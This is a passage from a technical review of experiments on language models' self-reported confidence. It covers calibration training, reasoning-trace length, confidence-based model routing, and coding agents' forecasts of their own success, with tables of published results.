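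On general questions, the researchers ran a simpler test of whether the small model could answer some questions alone with an error rate of at most 20%. They again used half of the questions to find a threshold, this time one that met the limit with 95% statistical confidence. They found no such threshold for any of the five reinforcement learning methods. With CalibSFT, they could accept between 17% and 23% of the answers, compared with 55% for a perfect ranking. Training on mathematics had made the model's reported confidence useful on other subjects, but only for the answers it was most confident in.

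### What training changes inside the model

Training a model to report its confidence could give it a new ability to assess its answers, or it could teach the model to report an assessment it already makes internally. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) present evidence for the second in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained a model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR: 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's reported confidence. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

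The researchers then measured how much training had changed the model's next-token probabilities at each position in a response. The largest change was at the digit that states the confidence. The probabilities at individual reasoning tokens changed far less, but there are so many of these tokens that they account for most of the total change. The researchers also examined which digits the model favoured at its intermediate layers. Before training, most of the probability ended up on high digits for both right and wrong answers. Training moved much of the probability for wrong answers to low digits.

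A third test compared the model's internal representations at the confidence digit before and after training, using a measure that equals 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry. The measure stayed close to 1 at every layer. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model converts an existing internal signal into a number, not the signal. This evidence is indirect, since similar geometry doesn't prove that the model computes its confidence in the same way.

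A classifier experiment by Damani and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained some classifiers to predict correctness from ordinary solutions and others to predict it from RLCR responses that included the uncertainty analysis. The analysis helped small classifiers, but a 7B classifier did about as well without it, because a model that large could extract the relevant information from the solution.

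If the signal already exists, a correction that needs less compute than reinforcement learning might be enough. Guo, Gu and colleagues tested some of these corrections. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence with one fitted parameter lowered the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69% of wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE to 0.036 and the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5 to 3%. Only about a quarter of the answers in this test were right, so a model could achieve much of this improvement by lowering its confidence on every answer. However, training also widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

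They also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it was unsure, so that software could search for information before the model settled on an answer. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, writing it gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. As with refusals, the developer fixes this trade-off during training.

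This training changed the model more deeply, and its representations diverged increasingly from the original ones in the later layers. The trained model and a small classifier that read its internal state at the marker together flagged 88% of wrong answers and about 25% of right ones. A classifier that read the internal state of the model before this training did almost as well, flagging 86% of wrong answers and 28% of right ones. An operator who can read a model's internal state might therefore get much of the benefit without retraining it, while one who sees only the text needs the model to report its doubt. All of these tests used factual questions, and the researchers expect that coding and agent tasks may need several markers for different kinds of failure.

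## Experiments on long reasoning traces

The RLCR models wrote short responses, while current reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, can write thousands of tokens. A longer trace gives the model more chances to detect a mistake, which could make its self-reported confidence more accurate. But the model could also use the extra text to justify its first guess, which would make it overconfident. Published experiments seem to support both possibilities.

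### Evidence that reasoning improves self-reports

The main evidence for an improvement comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same four families. They prompted each model to work out an answer, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten labels from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain short factual questions, and the other four sets contain harder multiple-choice questions from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

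The table gives results for three pairs of models on an easier set and a harder one.

| Model | Type | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SuperGPQA, non-mathematical: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | ordinary | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 33.3% | 0.431 | 0.522 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 40.1% | 0.245 | 0.537 |
| GLM-4 | ordinary | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 40.2% | 0.460 | 0.516 |
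| GLM-Z1 | reasoning | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 40.2% | 0.327 | 0.572 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | ordinary | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 23.8% | 0.494 | 0.567 |
| EXAONE-Deep | reasoning | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 30.9% | 0.396 | 0.542 |

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full results show this in only 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly worse ECE than Qwen2.5 on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro. The results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are also identical to the last digit on all six sets, probably because of a copying error. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

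Calibration usually improved more than discrimination, but discrimination matters more to a router that can tune its threshold. On the harder set, no model in the table had an AUROC above 0.572, so their confidence would barely help a router choose which answers to keep. The main results also come from runs in which the model always chose its most likely next token. With the random sampling its developers recommend, R1-Distill-Qwen still had a much lower ECE than Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was no better (0.767 against 0.769).

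The pattern nearly reversed when the researchers asked for a plain probability instead of a label. The reasoning model's AUROC was higher by 0.05 to 0.15 in all eight comparisons, which covered four pairs of models on both factual sets. But its ECE was worse in three of them, and R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184. An operator who asks a reasoning model for a number between 0 and 1 may therefore get a useful ranking with poor calibration.

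### Which parts of the trace matter

To find out when the improvement happens, the researchers cut each trace after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length, and had the model answer and state its confidence at each cut. For the reasoning models, calibration and discrimination improved steadily as the trace went on, although the trend in Qwen3's ECE was not statistically significant. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse. Accuracy changed little along the way, so better answers alone don't explain the better confidence reports.

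The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, gave them back to the model, and asked for its answer and confidence again.

| Trace | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
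| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence made little difference to calibration. Removing the alternatives it had considered hurt calibration most, making it about as poor as with no reasoning trace. Yoon and colleagues conclude that confidence reports improve because the model explores alternatives and revises earlier ideas.

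That conclusion is plausible, but the edit removed more than the alternatives. In the paper's example, a trace about the Danish Order of the Elephant shrinks from roughly 250 words to 60 and loses all its hedges. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of alternatives from the effects of hedging and length. Removing only the hedges made the model overconfident but improved its ranking of answers. On TriviaQA, it then almost always reported either 65% or 95% confidence, and the answers at 95% were usually right. A router would do better with those traces than with the complete ones, despite their worse calibration.

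Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces as examples. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796, and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because the baseline asks for confidence in a second message, which worked worse than asking for everything in one message. Compared with the single-message prompt, Qwen2.5's AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.784 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.720 to 0.696 on NonambigQA. The other two models still improved on both datasets.

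Making a reasoning model continue by adding "Wait," to the end of its trace did not reliably improve calibration, so extra length alone is not enough. The traces were also fairly short by current standards, limited to 4,096 tokens on the factual questions and 8,192 on the others.

### Evidence that longer reasoning increases overconfidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists attach a confidence level to many of their findings. They hid the level and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict whether it was low, medium, high or very high, with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

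To measure overconfidence, they scored the four levels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average prediction with the scientists' average. Gemini's predictions were 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. The second task was to predict how a World Health Organization agency had classified the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer. On that task, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

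Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The rise in overconfidence to 21.3% occurred within the first 2% of the range of budgets. A budget is only a limit, so it does not show how much reasoning the model wrote.

Letting the model search the web raised its accuracy to 88.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that a lack of information limits these models more than a lack of reasoning. But search may have made the task too easy, because the published IPCC reports print the confidence level right after each statement.

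A later paper, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026), seems from its title to support them. Hiremath and Hiremath argue that longer reasoning can make a model commit to its first idea and then accumulate support for it. They wrote 47 questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. It gets out on day 8, but a hasty reader divides 10 metres by the net gain of 1 metre a day and answers 10. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer under four instructions, then asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

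| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Write two or three sentences first | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Work step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check them | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

Accuracy rose with reasoning while average confidence was at least 95% under every instruction, so overconfidence was half as large with the most reasoning as with none. These figures therefore don't show that reasoning increases overconfidence. The paper bases its main claim on the expected calibration error (ECE), which was highest with brief reasoning, but the reported ECEs can't be right. Under the paper's formula, the ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the first reported ECE must be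 at least 0.493.

The study is also weak evidence because only 42% of all responses contained an answer and a confidence that the software could read, and the rest may disproportionately be cases where the model was unsure. The rise from 24.9 to 33.6 points between brief and step-by-step reasoning could be noise, since each condition had only about 40 to 50 usable responses.

### Which explanations the data can separate

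The real disagreement is therefore between Yoon and colleagues and Lacombe and colleagues, who measured different things. Yoon and colleagues measured how likely a model thinks its own answer is to be right, while Lacombe and colleagues had models predict how confident scientists are in a climate statement. If Gemini predicts "high" for a statement that scientists rated "medium", Lacombe and colleagues count this as overconfidence. But if asked how likely its prediction was to match the scientists' rating, Gemini might say 40%, which could be well calibrated. Both findings can be true, because reasoning could make a model overrate the evidence for climate claims and also make it better at judging its own answers.

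Differences in the models, budgets and prompts could also explain the disagreement. The first study let open-weight models write traces of any length up to a generous limit, while the second gave one commercial model budgets of varying tightness. No experiment ran the same model on both tasks, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the task, the model or the budgets. A direct test would be to ask Gemini, at every budget, for the probability that its predicted level is right.

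Lacombe and colleagues' point about missing information can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues found better calibration even on factual questions where reasoning barely raised accuracy. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 but had better ECE and AUROC.

Differences in training can't explain everything either, because Qwen3 uses the same weights with and without extended reasoning. In a version of the test whose prompt listed only the verbal labels, extended reasoning lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

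The first study is more relevant to a router because it measures the quantity that the router compares with its threshold. It supports asking for confidence after the reasoning instead of before it, as do the revisions in the CALIBER experiment. It does not show that a 20,000-token trace gives a better confidence report than a 2,000-token trace.

### Inserting a sentence of confidence or doubt

A trace can contain remarks about confidence, such as "I'm not sure about this date," long before the final answer. If models ask for help more often after writing such remarks, the remarks may not be the cause, since a hard question could lead to both. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested the effect directly in *Nudgeability* by changing one sentence and keeping everything before it the same.

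In one experiment, reasoning models received questions that require two or more facts, along with a tool they could call instead of answering. For StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the tool was a web search. For MuSiQue, whose prompts already contained the relevant passages, the tool was a helper that picks out the most useful passage. The software saved the model's trace up to the end of its reasoning and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then continued and either answered or called the tool. The software recorded this choice without running the tool.

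In one example, the question is whether Gandhi watched the TV show *Bonanza*. The model's trace includes the dates of Gandhi's death (1948) and the show's first broadcast (1959), mentions a possible web search to confirm them, and concludes that the answer should be false. After the sentence of doubt, the model searches for the dates anyway.

Nine open-weight models, from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM-Z1 families, attempted up to 1,000 questions from each set. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the model called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

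The researchers also measured whether the sentences changed the right decisions. A change is well targeted if the model switches to the tool on a question it gets wrong unaided, or to answering unaided on one it gets right. A median of 42% of changes were well targeted, only two percentage points more than if the same number of changes had fallen on random questions. The random figure is below 50% because most changes were switches to the tool, and the models could already answer most of the questions.

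| Model and question set | Tool use, original run | After confidence | After doubt | Well-targeted changes, compared with random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 8.5% | 22.3% | +18.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 14.8% | 13.4% | 79.9% | −0.4 |
| GLM-Z1-32B, MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.3% | 15.6% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 80.5% | 57.0% | 95.9% | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, StrategyQA | 32.5% | 26.6% | 43.9% | +11.1 |

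The models responded very differently to the sentence of doubt. Gemma 4 E4B called the tool on 80% of MuSiQue questions after reading it, although it could answer 62% of them unaided. Qwen3-4B called the tool less often but much more selectively. Of the 18 combinations, five were better than random by a statistically clear margin and one was worse.

Because both versions share the same question and earlier reasoning, the difference in tool use must come from the inserted sentence. Restarting the model without adding a sentence changed tool use by a median of only 0.3 points, so the interruption was not responsible. A neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at", had little effect in most cases, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's tool use on StrategyQA by 31.4 points. Comparing confidence with doubt is therefore more reliable than comparing either with a neutral sentence.

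The experiment shows that a statement of confidence can affect what a model does next, whether or not the statement is true. It doesn't measure the accuracy of models' self-reported confidence, because the researchers wrote the sentences and inserted the same ones on easy and hard questions. The poor targeting is also limited evidence, because a model that always followed the inserted sentence would do no better than random on this measure, yet would make good decisions if the sentence came from an accurate source. Still, most models did little to resist a misleading sentence when their own reasoning was sound.

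In the original runs, the models decided unprompted when to use the tool. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they used it more often on questions they got wrong unaided, but the median difference was only 5.6 points. Even when the prompt described the tool as a free expert that returns correct answers, the open-weight models answered 19% to 96% of questions themselves. Of the questions they answered themselves, 11% to 45% were ones they had got wrong unaided. This is a reason to have software compare a confidence score with a threshold, as in a cascade, instead of letting the model decide when it needs help.

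### Switching models between reasoning steps

A router can also switch models during the reasoning, using the large model for difficult steps and then returning to the small one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* with a method called STEER, which treats each block of text between blank lines as a step.

STEER computes its confidence signal from logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For each token in a step, STEER takes the highest logit. It then averages these over the mathematical expressions in the step, or over all tokens if the task is not mathematical. When several next tokens are equally suitable, the probability is split among them, but they can all have high logits.

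A raw average has no natural threshold, so STEER compares each step with the same step in other questions. The scores tend to form two clusters, which the software models as two bell curves, one confident (c) and one unconfident (u). For a score Φ, the probability that it belongs to the confident cluster is

Pr(c | Φ) = π_c N_c(Φ) / (π_c N_c(Φ) + π_u N_u(Φ))

where N_c and N_u are the heights of the two curves at Φ, and π_c and π_u are the clusters' shares of all scores. If the probability is at or above the threshold, the small model writes the next step. Otherwise the large model does. The large model also rewrites the first step if the small model's version scores too low, but later steps stay as they are.

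The table gives averages over three benchmarks of each type. The last column is the accuracy expected from sending a random share of whole questions to the large model, using as much computation as STEER.

| Models | Tasks | Small model | Large model | STEER | Computation saved | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | mathematics | 36.2% | 44.9% | 44.9% | 18% | 42.4% |
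| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | mathematics | 35.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 38% | 37.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | planning, multi-step questions, logic | 47.8% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 31% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | planning, multi-step questions, logic | 27.9% | 54.0% | 45.5% | 30% | 44.3% |

STEER matched the large model on mathematics with less computation, but scored 5 to 9 percentage points lower on the other tasks. It beat random routing by 1 to 2.5 points in every case, so the signal helps modestly. Lee and colleagues tried every threshold in steps of 0.1 and reported the best result, apparently choosing the threshold on the same questions they used for evaluation, which probably inflates these results slightly.

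The paper's headline result is "+20% accuracy" with 48% less computation on AIME, a competition for high-school students. The 20% is a relative gain, from 8.33% for the large model to 10.0% for STEER. These percentages are consistent with a set of 120 problems, so STEER solved two more than the large model. With the Gemma models, it solved two fewer.

In *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, Si, Lee and Bastani (2026) object that STEER judges each step in isolation and needs a search to set its threshold. They trained a small neural network to decide when to switch models, using the confidence score, the step number, the step's length and other simple features. With Qwen models on GSM8K, the network matched STEER's accuracy with 24% less computation. The study doesn't test the network without the confidence score, so it doesn't show how much of the result depends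 on confidence.

They also tried both methods with GPT-4.1-mini as the large model.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-mini alone | STEER | STEER's cost, relative to GPT-4.1-mini | Trained network | Network's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.2% | 94.5% | 208% | 94.5% | 70% |
| MATH500 | 84.8% | 84.0% | 63% | 85.0% | 38% |
| OmniMath | 43.0% | 30.0% | 25% | 38.6% | 85% |

STEER cost twice as much as GPT-4.1-mini alone on GSM8K, probably because the operator pays to send the trace again whenever the large model takes over. On OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, the small model was apparently Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scores 28.2% alone. Sending a random quarter of the problems to GPT-4.1-mini would have cost about as much as STEER and scored about 32%. The trained network did no better by this standard, since random routing at its cost would have scored about 41%. OpenAI's interface provides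 the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens and no logits, so the researchers had to use a cruder signal here.

STEER never asks the model how confident it is, so even where it works well, it isn't evidence for stated confidence. A model's logits could separate good steps from bad ones even if the model stated 95% confidence after every step. Lee and colleagues compared logits with token probabilities and entropy, but not with any self-report. The closest method they tested was SpecReason, in which the large model scores each step the small model writes. SpecReason did worse than STEER on most benchmarks, but it tests a model's opinion of another model's work, not its own. Lee and colleagues also tested ordinary chat models, not reasoning models that write long traces.

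## Experiments that ask agents whether they will succeed

In most experiments, agents expect to succeed much more often than they do, even though they get more evidence about their work than a model that only writes a reasoning trace. A coding agent, for example, can run tests and read the error messages. Inflated forecasts can still help a router if they are higher for runs that succeed than for runs that fail, but the results on this are mixed.

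### Forecasts before and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of problems in real software projects. For each task, the agent writes a patch (changes to the project's code), and it succeeds if the patch passes the benchmark's tests.

A separate copy of the same model made each forecast. Before the work, this copy could read the task and the project's files but couldn't run code. After the work, it could also read the patch. In a third version, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before forecasting. Each forecast is therefore a model's estimate of what a copy of itself can do, not an agent's report on its own run.

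| Model and success rate | When it forecast | Average forecast | AUROC (95% interval) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.33 |
| | after | 73% | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.40 |
| | after looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | after | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | after looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.51 |
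| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.34 |
| | after | 61% | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.36 |
| | after looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) | 0.26 |

Every average forecast is far above the success rate. If each model had always forecast its own success rate, the Brier scores would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, better than any in the table.

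The forecasts also ranked tasks poorly, although the experiment was too small to show how poorly. Gemini solved only 22 tasks and GPT only 35, so the intervals are wide. The interval for GPT's forecasts after the work runs from slightly below 0.5, which is chance, to 0.70, and a score of 0.70 would be good enough for some cascades. Only Claude's forecasts after looking for bugs have an interval that is entirely, though barely, above 0.5.

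For all three models, the AUROC was lower after the forecaster had seen the patch. But none of the three differences is statistically clear, and they would all point the same way about one time in four even if seeing the patch made no difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the forecaster from how hard the task is. In one example, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The forecast before the work was 45%, because the model might not know the exact name of the setting. It rose to 82% after the forecaster read the patch, which looked sound but failed.

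A second opinion from another model would not have helped much. Before starting work, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed (a forecast above or below 50%) for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence, because on a sample of 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini gave higher forecasts to GPT's patches than to Gemini's.

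There is better evidence that forecasts made before starting a task carry some information. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. All were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, while Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. These tasks take one step, so the result is only weak evidence about long runs.

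### Whether looking for bugs helps

Telling the forecaster to look for bugs lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 percentage points and gave the best calibration for all three models. A router that accepts patches with forecasts of 70% or higher would accept 45% of the failed patches with this prompt, compared with 72% with the ordinary prompt.

The prompt could do this by lowering all forecasts equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged, or by lowering the forecasts for bad patches more, which improves the ranking. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing the average drop for patches that passed with the average drop for patches that failed.

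| Model | Drop for patches that passed (points) | Drop for patches that failed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt only shifted the scale of the forecasts, which an operator could do more cheaply by fitting a correction to past forecasts. Such a correction lowered the ECE of GPT's ordinary forecasts to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt, but left their weak ranking unchanged. The bug-finding prompt more than doubled the average cost of a forecast, from $0.23 to $0.52.

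For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger for failed patches, so the search for bugs seems to have found some, though the differences are not statistically clear (p = 0.18 and 0.09). In one case, a patch that failed was supposed to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary forecast was 85%. The forecaster that looked for bugs gave 25%, after finding that the patch fetched the identifier but another function would leave it out of the output.

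Operators can also combine the forecasts made before and after the work. Kaddour and colleagues favour taking the lower of the two because it improves calibration. But taking the higher gave better rankings for GPT (AUROC 0.68, against 0.57 for the lower) and Claude (0.65 against 0.54). The higher forecast may therefore be the better choice for a router that can tune its threshold, if the result holds in a larger sample.

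### Forecasts during the work

A forecast made partway through a run could save more money than one made at the end, because the router could stop a failing run early. Kaddour and colleagues had a copy of the model read the agent's trajectory at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and forecast the outcome.

| Model | Average forecast at 25%, 50% and 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
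| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Average confidence fell during the runs, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), the opposite of what routing requires. At the 75% mark, a threshold of 0.50 would have escalated at least two thirds of Claude's runs, including many that were about to succeed. Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose to 0.64, but with 22 successes this is only about two standard errors above chance. A live router also couldn't query the model at exactly these points, because the length of a run isn't known in advance.

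Barkan and colleagues ran ten OpenAI and Claude configurations on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems, with a limit of 70 tool calls. The working agent itself estimated how likely it was to resolve the issue after every call, and once more after submitting its work.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models ranked tasks better as they worked, but only four of the ten configurations, all four from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after the first call.

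The two experiments seem to give conflicting results for Claude, whose forecasts fell in one and rose in the other. The models and tasks were different, but the prompts may matter more. Kaddour and colleagues gave the trajectory to a separate copy of the model and asked it to look for signs of confusion. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its forecast and told it that the limit of 70 calls was more than the task strictly needed. An agent may give higher forecasts for its own work than a reviewer told to look for problems. Testing this would require asking both about the same runs.

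Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning models to forecast better, because their training might encourage them to notice and correct mistakes. But the reasoning models o1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the non-reasoning models, and sometimes did worse. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves confidence reports, because they tested single questions, where the model has all its evidence when it answers. An agent has to forecast steps it hasn't taken yet. The two Claude models were also limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens, and newer models may behave differently.

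### How forecasts compare with a step count

In the ALFWorld runs that Lin and colleagues used to measure dependence between steps, the agents also forecast at every step whether the whole task would succeed. Agents built on Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same kind of forecast on 300 HotpotQA questions, which they had up to six steps to answer by searching for articles. The table gives the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs still going, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

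| Task and model | Success rate | Gap at early steps (points) | Gap at late steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Overconfidence grew in every case. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts, but the ALFWorld figures come from hundreds of runs. Overconfidence grew partly because easy tasks finish early and drop out of the averages. With Qwen on HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that took three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit. An agent still working at a late step is probably on a hard task and should lower its forecast, but these agents didn't lower theirs enough. The loss of easy tasks can't explain the Sonnet models' rising overconfidence, because Barkan and colleagues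 kept finished runs in their averages.

A single calibration score for the whole run can hide this problem. Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA was a moderate 0.125 because its early underconfidence and late overconfidence partly cancelled out. Recalibrating all steps with one curve lowered the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

Lin and colleagues compared the forecasts with the step-index baseline, which predicts success from the number of steps so far.

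| Task and model | AUROC, agent's forecast | AUROC, step index | Brier, agent's forecast | Brier, step index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

In ALFWorld, counting steps predicted success much better than asking the agent. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC well below chance, so higher forecasts tended to go with failure. On HotpotQA, neither signal was clearly better with Qwen. With Gemini, the agent's forecasts ranked outcomes clearly better than the step index, which had an AUROC of 0.495, but the forecasts had a worse Brier score. Gemini's runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step count had little room to vary. ALFWorld runs could last up to 50 steps, and failed runs often reached that limit.

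The ALFWorld result is bad for a router that uses one threshold for the whole run, but the forecasts may still be informative at a given step. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, half of which succeed. At step 5, it forecasts 60% in the runs that will succeed and 50% in the others. Forty of the successful runs finish before step 40. In the remaining 60 runs, the agent's forecast at step 40 is 90% if the run will succeed and 80% if it will fail. The forecasts separate success from failure perfectly at each step. But when both steps are pooled, their AUROC is only 0.58, because the failing runs have higher forecasts at step 40 than the successful runs had at step 5. Using only the step number, and ranking earlier steps as more likely to succeed, gives an AUROC of 0.67.

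An operator could get around this by setting a separate threshold for each step. At a fixed step, the step index is the same for every run and can't distinguish them, so any information in the forecast is a gain. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also objects that pooled scores mix foresight with the effects of step number and task difficulty. Until someone measures the AUROC of the ALFWorld forecasts within each step, it is unclear how much of the poor result comes from late overconfidence and how much from an inability to tell good runs from bad ones.

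Correcting the scale of the forecasts doesn't fix their ranking. For Llama, the best correction that kept the forecasts in order gave nearly every checkpoint the same value, about 11%. The ECE fell to almost zero, but the AUROC was 0.498. Multiplying the agents' confidences in their individual steps gave a better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.732 for Qwen and 0.662 for Llama, probably in part because the product shrinks with every step and so reflects the number of steps taken.

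Confidence in individual steps, however, gave no useful warning of mistakes. Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through a run on average, and Llama about a fifth. At that step, Qwen stated 86% confidence and Llama 84%. Llama's steps were correct about 96% of the time and its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points too low on average, which implies an average stated confidence of about 84%. It was therefore about as confident at its first mistake as at other steps. When the first mistake came early, Qwen succeeded in only 3% of runs and Llama in 6%, so a router would have needed the warning at that point.

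These long runs come from one simulated household and two small models, and Lin and colleagues discarded three of Llama's 16 batches because the planning software was too slow. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five larger models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and reports that early uncertainty signals can't predict failure in long research tasks. Research agents often abandon one line of search for another, so doubt about an early step may have little to do with the final answer.

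### Decisions based on inflated forecasts

An agent could also use its own forecast to decide whether to attempt a task. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a Python function. A correct function earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, without a reasoning trace but with all the earlier contracts and results in its context.

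On average, half of the tasks were ones the model could solve. If it accepts a share a of those and a share b of the others, its average profit per contract is

(a − b)/2 dollars

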